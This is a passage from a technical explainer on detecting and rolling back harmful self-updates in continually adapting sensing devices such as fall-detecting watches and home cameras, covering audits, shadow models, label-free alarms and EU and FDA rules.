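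Gong and colleagues had found the opposite for NOTE. It cut the error on HARTH from 62.6% to 51.0%, and also helped with phone-sensor recordings of daily life and driving videos altered to show rain. The different starting models could explain the disagreement. Gong and colleagues trained theirs on 15 people with NOTE's special normalisation built in, while Zhou and colleagues used the same model, trained on one person, for every method. A product's population model would be trained on many more people than either. NOTE's gain may depend on preparation that a manufacturer can do before release but not in a later software update.

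Recurring conditions are more encouraging, because the daily cycle of light in front of a home camera resembles the repeated streams on which models with partial resets kept improving. If the owner has done a calibration session, the distance penalty, the frozen teacher and the reset can all use the calibrated model instead of the factory model, so that a reset doesn't erase what the owner taught it. The reset interval also needs rethinking. At 225 batches a day, 1,000 batches take 4.4 days, and relearning for 200 batches after each reset would take most of a day.

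The image tests cover longer periods than the wearable ones, but they may still be too short. Sójka and colleagues found that, with CoTTA, a teacher with α = 0.0001 beat a frozen one over 20 repetitions but fell far below it over 100. A home camera goes through 100 sunsets in just over three months, while the HARTH and phone recordings that Gong and colleagues used lasted seven days.

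## How is a harmful update caught?

None of the restraints in the previous section works every time, so a device that keeps learning also needs a way to detect updates that make its model worse. The easiest measurements to take are the least useful because they come from the model being tested.

### Why a drifting model can look healthy

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) tested Tent on a changing sequence of damaged images in 100 classes. As accuracy fell, the model became more confident, as it did in the SCALAR tests, and increasingly predicted only a few classes. The paper also used average confidence to estimate accuracy on images in ten classes. The estimate was off by an average of 6 points when Tent restarted for each kind of damage, but by 41 points when it kept adapting through all 15 kinds. Confidence tracked accuracy reasonably well until the model began to fail,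 so a developer relying on it could miss the failure.

Accuracy measured against pseudo-labels is even less informative. A model that labels every window "rest" scores 100% against its own labels. Holding back a fifth of those labels as a test set doesn't help, since the same model produced them. The user may not notice the harm either, as with the fall detector that lost half of its recall.

### Testing before training

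A true label is most useful as a test before the model has trained on it. Each time the user answers a question, the device can compare the answer with the prediction it had already made, record the result, and only then add the example to the training data. Engineers call this test-then-train evaluation. It needs no extra questions and uses every labelled example as a test. If the device trains on the example first, the model may get it right only because it has memorised it.

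The resulting score averages over a series of slightly different models, so months of good results can mask a recent decline. A developer can avoid this by averaging only the latest answers, but the score will be noisier. The score also covers only the moments the device asked about. As in the earlier stair-climbing example, asking about hard moments makes the score too low, and it may change when the choice of questions changes, even if the model stays the same.

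### Running the old model beside the new one

In shadow running, the device runs two versions of the model on the same data but acts on the output of only one. The silent version can be a new candidate or an old copy kept for comparison. Even without labels, comparing their outputs limits how much accuracy an update could have lost. If they agree on 97% of windows, their accuracies can't differ by more than 3 points.

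Lim and colleagues compute such a disagreement rate between the adapted model and the original on each batch. They take a high rate as a sign of difficult conditions and strengthen the penalty that pulls the model back towards its earlier adapted state. On a personal device, a high rate is ambiguous, as PeTTA's divergence is, because it may only mean that the model has adapted to its owner.

To find out which version is more accurate, the device needs labels only for the windows where the old and new versions disagree. Suppose they disagree on 10% of windows. The old version is right on 7% of all windows, the new one on 2%, and both are wrong on the remaining 1%, so the new version is 5 points less accurate. If the device asked for 20 labels, all at disagreements, the old version would be right on 14 and the new one on 4, on average. If the two versions were equally accurate, a result at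 least that lopsided in the old one's favour would occur about once in 65 tries. Twenty randomly chosen windows would include only two disagreements on average.

This method requires running both models all the time, at least on motion data, because questions about movement have to be asked right away. It also can't detect mistakes that both models make.

### A check before each update goes live

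A device can also reject an update unless the updated model does better on some of the user's labelled examples. The speech implant's background training and *GazeAgent*'s personal modules both worked this way.

Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, tested the idea at Google on a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. Each phone trained a personal copy of the model on the oldest 80% of its stored text, then tested both the original and the copy on the newest 20%. Testing on later text is stricter than testing on a random fifth, because the user's vocabulary may have changed since.

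Over 500,000 phones reported results. The original model predicted 16.6% of words correctly. The best training settings raised this to 19.0%, and 47% of users gained at least 2 percentage points, but the worst settings lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points. The researchers propose a check that accepts or rejects each personal model, but they tested the models on stored text, not in live use.

A keyboard that predicts the next word gets labels easily, because the word the user types next is the label. That label is weaker evidence when the user accepts the keyboard's suggestion, because the model influenced the choice. Most sensing devices have far fewer labels, so the check is more likely to miss a harmful update. Suppose an update lowers accuracy by 2 points, changing 4% of predictions from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. On 50 held-out examples, the updated model will still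 score higher than the old one about one time in four.

A device that updates every night could accept a series of slightly harmful updates. Comparing every candidate with a fixed reference, such as the model from the user's calibration session, reveals the accumulated harm, which a comparison with only last night's model would miss. The device can also require a clear margin of improvement, though it will then reject some useful updates.

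The held-out examples also become less reliable with reuse. If the device tests many candidate updates on the same 50 examples and keeps the best, it becomes more likely to pick one that scored well by luck, so it needs to replace the examples from time to time.

### The cost of a random audit

To estimate a model's overall accuracy, the device has to ask the user about randomly chosen moments, including those when the model is confident. Questions about uncertain moments improve the model more, but they rarely reveal confident mistakes. A device can ask both kinds of question as long as it computes accuracy only from the random ones.

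The standard error of an accuracy estimate from n random labels is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy. For p = 0.9 and n = 100, this is the 3 points mentioned earlier. Suppose the device raises an alarm when an audit of 100 labels measures accuracy below about 85%. If the true accuracy is still 90%, about 5% of audits will raise a false alarm. If it has fallen to 85%, only about half of audits will detect the drop.

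The next table applies the same 5% false-alarm rate to other audit sizes. The third column gives the fall that the audit would detect four times out of five, and the last column assumes the user answers three random questions a day.

| Random labels | Standard error (points) | Detectable fall (points) | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 | 16 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 8 | 33 |
| 250 | 1.9 | 5 | 83 |
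| 1,000 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 333 |

Detecting a 5-point fall in accuracy takes nearly three months of questions, assuming the developer knows the starting accuracy exactly. If the developer has to measure it with a second audit of the same size, each audit needs about 540 labels. By then, the season, the user's habits and the model will all have changed. One person's answers to randomly chosen questions can reveal a collapse within days, but slow drift will usually go unnoticed for months.

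### A fixed test set for rare events

Random audits can't measure recall for falls. Only one second in 7,400 contains a fall, so a random sample of 100 windows will almost never include one. Finding ten falls would take about 74,000 labels.

A developer can instead store recordings of known falls and run every new version of the model on them. With 50 recorded falls and a recall of 0.80, the standard error of the recall is just under 6 percentage points, so a loss as large as the fall detector's would have been obvious before any user received the new version. The set also needs recordings of ordinary movements, because a model that labels every movement a fall has perfect recall.

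Such a set must stay out of training, including replay, and it becomes outdated over time. If it contains only simulated falls by young volunteers, a model can keep a perfect score while getting worse at detecting its owner's falls. A passing result is therefore weak evidence that the model still works for this person, though a sharp drop is strong evidence of damage.

### Pooling results across users

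Manufacturers can get around the shortage of labels by combining results from many devices. Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021) describe Apple's system for this in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*. They say that results are too uncertain to be useful until they are combined across many devices. Ten random labels from each of 100 users would reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

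Pooling works for a fault that affects everyone, such as a bad software release, but it can hide a fault that affects only a few users. If 5% of users lose 20 points of accuracy, the average falls by 1 point, which is too small to detect reliably with 1,000 labels. Google's researchers therefore also plotted how many users gained or lost each amount of accuracy. When each user supplies few labels, some of the differences in such plots are due to chance. If the model is 90% accurate for everyone and each person supplies 100 labels, its measured accuracy will be 87% or lower for about one person in five.

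Paulik and colleagues also explain that user corrections make a poor test set, because a dictation system that counted only edited transcripts would be tested mostly on mistakes that people had caught. They suggest asking users to rate some interactions, or using a slower, more accurate model to produce the reference answers. Ratings depend on users being willing to give them, and the slower model can make the same mistakes as the smaller one.

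In Apple's system, the stored recordings and other user data never leave the phone. The phone sends evaluation results and some technical statistics, and the server removes identifiers such as network addresses. Users can see what their phone has shared. Apple adds statistical noise to model updates because they reveal much more than a few accuracy figures. But evaluation results can still be sensitive. For example, a report that a watch detected three real falls this month reveals something about its wearer's health.

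The privacy protections also affect whose data is in the results. Apple's system includes only people who opt in, and only when their phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Paulik and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions can introduce bias. People who rarely charge their phone at home, or who are wary of sharing data, may be missing from the average.

### Alarms that need no labels

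Because labels are scarce, researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the model's behaviour. *AETTA* runs each batch through the network several times with dropout, as BiTTA does, and counts how often the prediction changes. It then corrects for overconfidence:

estimated error = disagreement × (H / H_max)⁻³

Here H is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and H_max is its value when all classes are equally common. If the predictions concentrate in a few classes, H falls and the estimated error rises. Averaged over six adaptation methods that restarted for each kind of damage, the estimates were off by 5.1 points with ten classes and 9.6 with 1,000, while average confidence was off by 6.4 and 21.7 points. The method did worse in some combinations, such as EATA with 100 classes, where it was off by 20 points.

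The correction goes wrong during an evening of rest, as SCALAR does. Suppose a watch recognises nine activities and gives rest an average probability of 90%. H is then 0.53, against a maximum of 2.20, so the correction multiplies the disagreement by 70. If the prediction changes for 1% of windows, the estimated error is 70%, even though the wearer may only be watching television.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built an alarm with a statistical guarantee. They mark a prediction as suspect when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Some suspect predictions turn out to be right, and 1,000 labelled examples from before release show how many. For classification errors, the bound is

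error in use ≥ share of suspect predictions in use − share suspect but correct before release

If 30% of predictions are suspect in use, and 6% were suspect but correct before release, the error is at least 24%. The alarm goes off when this lower bound, with an allowance for chance, exceeds the original error by a set tolerance. After each update, the method runs the new model on the same 1,000 examples and resets the threshold, so that the model's growing confidence doesn't prevent an alarm. In the tests, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%, no matter how long the stream was.

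On images with severe noise, the alarm went off within 25 batches for each adaptation method. It did not go off on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. It also detected a collapse that Schirmer and colleagues deliberately caused by running Tent with very large updates.

The guarantee assumes that confidence separates right from wrong predictions about as well in use as it did before release, which nobody can check without labels. This mostly held in tests. The alarm failed for methods that adapt only the last layer, because the suspect predictions no longer stood out. Measuring each example's distance to the nearest class prototype largely fixed this. The failure matters for wearables, where retraining the last layer is one of the ways to personalise that takes the least compute. The guarantee also requires independent examples, and consecutive four-second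 windows from one person are far from independent.

The alarm can also be slow, because it tracks the average error since the start. Suppose a model's error is 10% for 30 days and then rises to 30%, and the tolerance is 5 points. The average takes 10 days to pass 15% after the rise. If the first period had lasted 300 days, it would take 100 days. Restarting the average every month would speed this up, but each restart has its own 20% chance of a false alarm.

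D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), looks for disagreement instead. It draws many plausible versions of the model's last layer and records the largest disagreement between any version and the model on familiar data. In use, it raises an alarm when the disagreement is higher than 90% of the recorded values. That gives a false-alarm rate of about 10% per check on unchanged data, so a weekly check would give about five false alarms a year.

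On three data sets where models are known to get worse, D3M used 50 examples to detect the problem 99% of the time for tissue images from new hospitals, 74% for a new set of everyday photographs and 69% for heart-disease records, though the last figure varied widely between runs (standard deviation 33 points). It rarely raised an alarm on hospital records where the model's performance hardly changed over time. D3M needs no training data after release, which suits a small device, but it monitors a fixed model. If the model keeps adapting, the recorded values no longer describe it, and the developer would presumably have to measure them again after each update.

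A third approach is to test the model on stored inputs. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) keeps one input for each class, starting with artificial images and replacing them with confident examples from the stream. From time to time, the current model classifies all of them again. If it puts more than 25% of them into a single class, the device restores the original model. Unlike *AETTA*'s correction, this check doesn't depend on how common each class is in the stream, so an evening of rest wouldn't trigger it.

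In 100 runs on images with artificial fog, the full method never collapsed, while three other recent methods did so in 33 to 66 runs. It is much less sensitive to partial harm to the model. Over 15 kinds of image damage in a row, it averaged 40.8% accuracy, compared with 49.6% when the researchers reset the model before each kind. The 25% threshold also doesn't work with few classes. A watch that recognizes nine activities could label all its stored stair-climbing as walking and still put only two of the nine inputs, or 22%, into one class. A fall detector has two classes, so even a perfect model would exceed 25% and reset itself at every check.

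### Going back to an earlier version

Detecting a harmful update helps only if the device has a good model to return to. *AETTA* reset the model whenever its estimated accuracy dropped suddenly or kept falling. This raised accuracy by 11.7 points on average and did 3 points better than a method that knew when the conditions changed. Automatic resets can also fail. SAR resets when its confidence becomes extreme, but in tests by Hwang and colleagues, its accuracy on a continuous stream of shuffled images fell to 2% by the last kind of damage.

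How far back to roll the model depends on how long the drift went unnoticed. If drift took two months to show up in an audit, last week's version is already damaged. A device can keep the factory model, the calibrated model and a few dated copies, then test them all on the same recent labels. These copies take little storage if the model is personalized through small modules or a new last layer.

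The data need restoring too. If the device keeps the pseudo-labels that the faulty version produced, the next round of training will bring the fault back. When Hwang and colleagues reset the model, they clear the stored inputs as well as the parameters. The user's own answers can stay, as long as the device rebalances them.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. According to paragraph 4 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, their makers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. The article also requires makers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness.

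These obligations don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include emotion recognition, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems sold before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Because the exemption depends on design, a model that only keeps learning as its maker planned may well keep it.

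Many of the devices discussed here will probably never be high-risk. The amending regulation says that functions meant solely for user assistance or convenience are not safety functions, which would seem to cover a wristband that controls a cursor. A fall detector sold as a medical device is more likely to qualify. Even for high-risk devices, Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, no audit size and no limit on how much a model may drift. The maker decides what "as far as possible" means and has to defend that choice. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

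Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a medical device can submit a plan for changing its AI software after sale. The plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and release them, and how it will assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device, and the maker can then make the described changes without a new application for each one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) calls this pre-authorisation. The final guidance added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists.

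For a fall-detection watch, such a plan might say that the maker will retrain each wearer's model monthly and release the new version only if recall on 200 stored falls stays above 0.80. The maker proposes the test set, threshold and method, and the agency decides whether they are good enough. This gives the agency something concrete to examine before sale, which Article 15 alone does not. But the guidance on what a plan should contain isn't binding, and it covers only medical devices. If the stored falls don't resemble the wearer's, the maker could follow the plan exactly and the watch could still get worse at detecting that wearer's falls.
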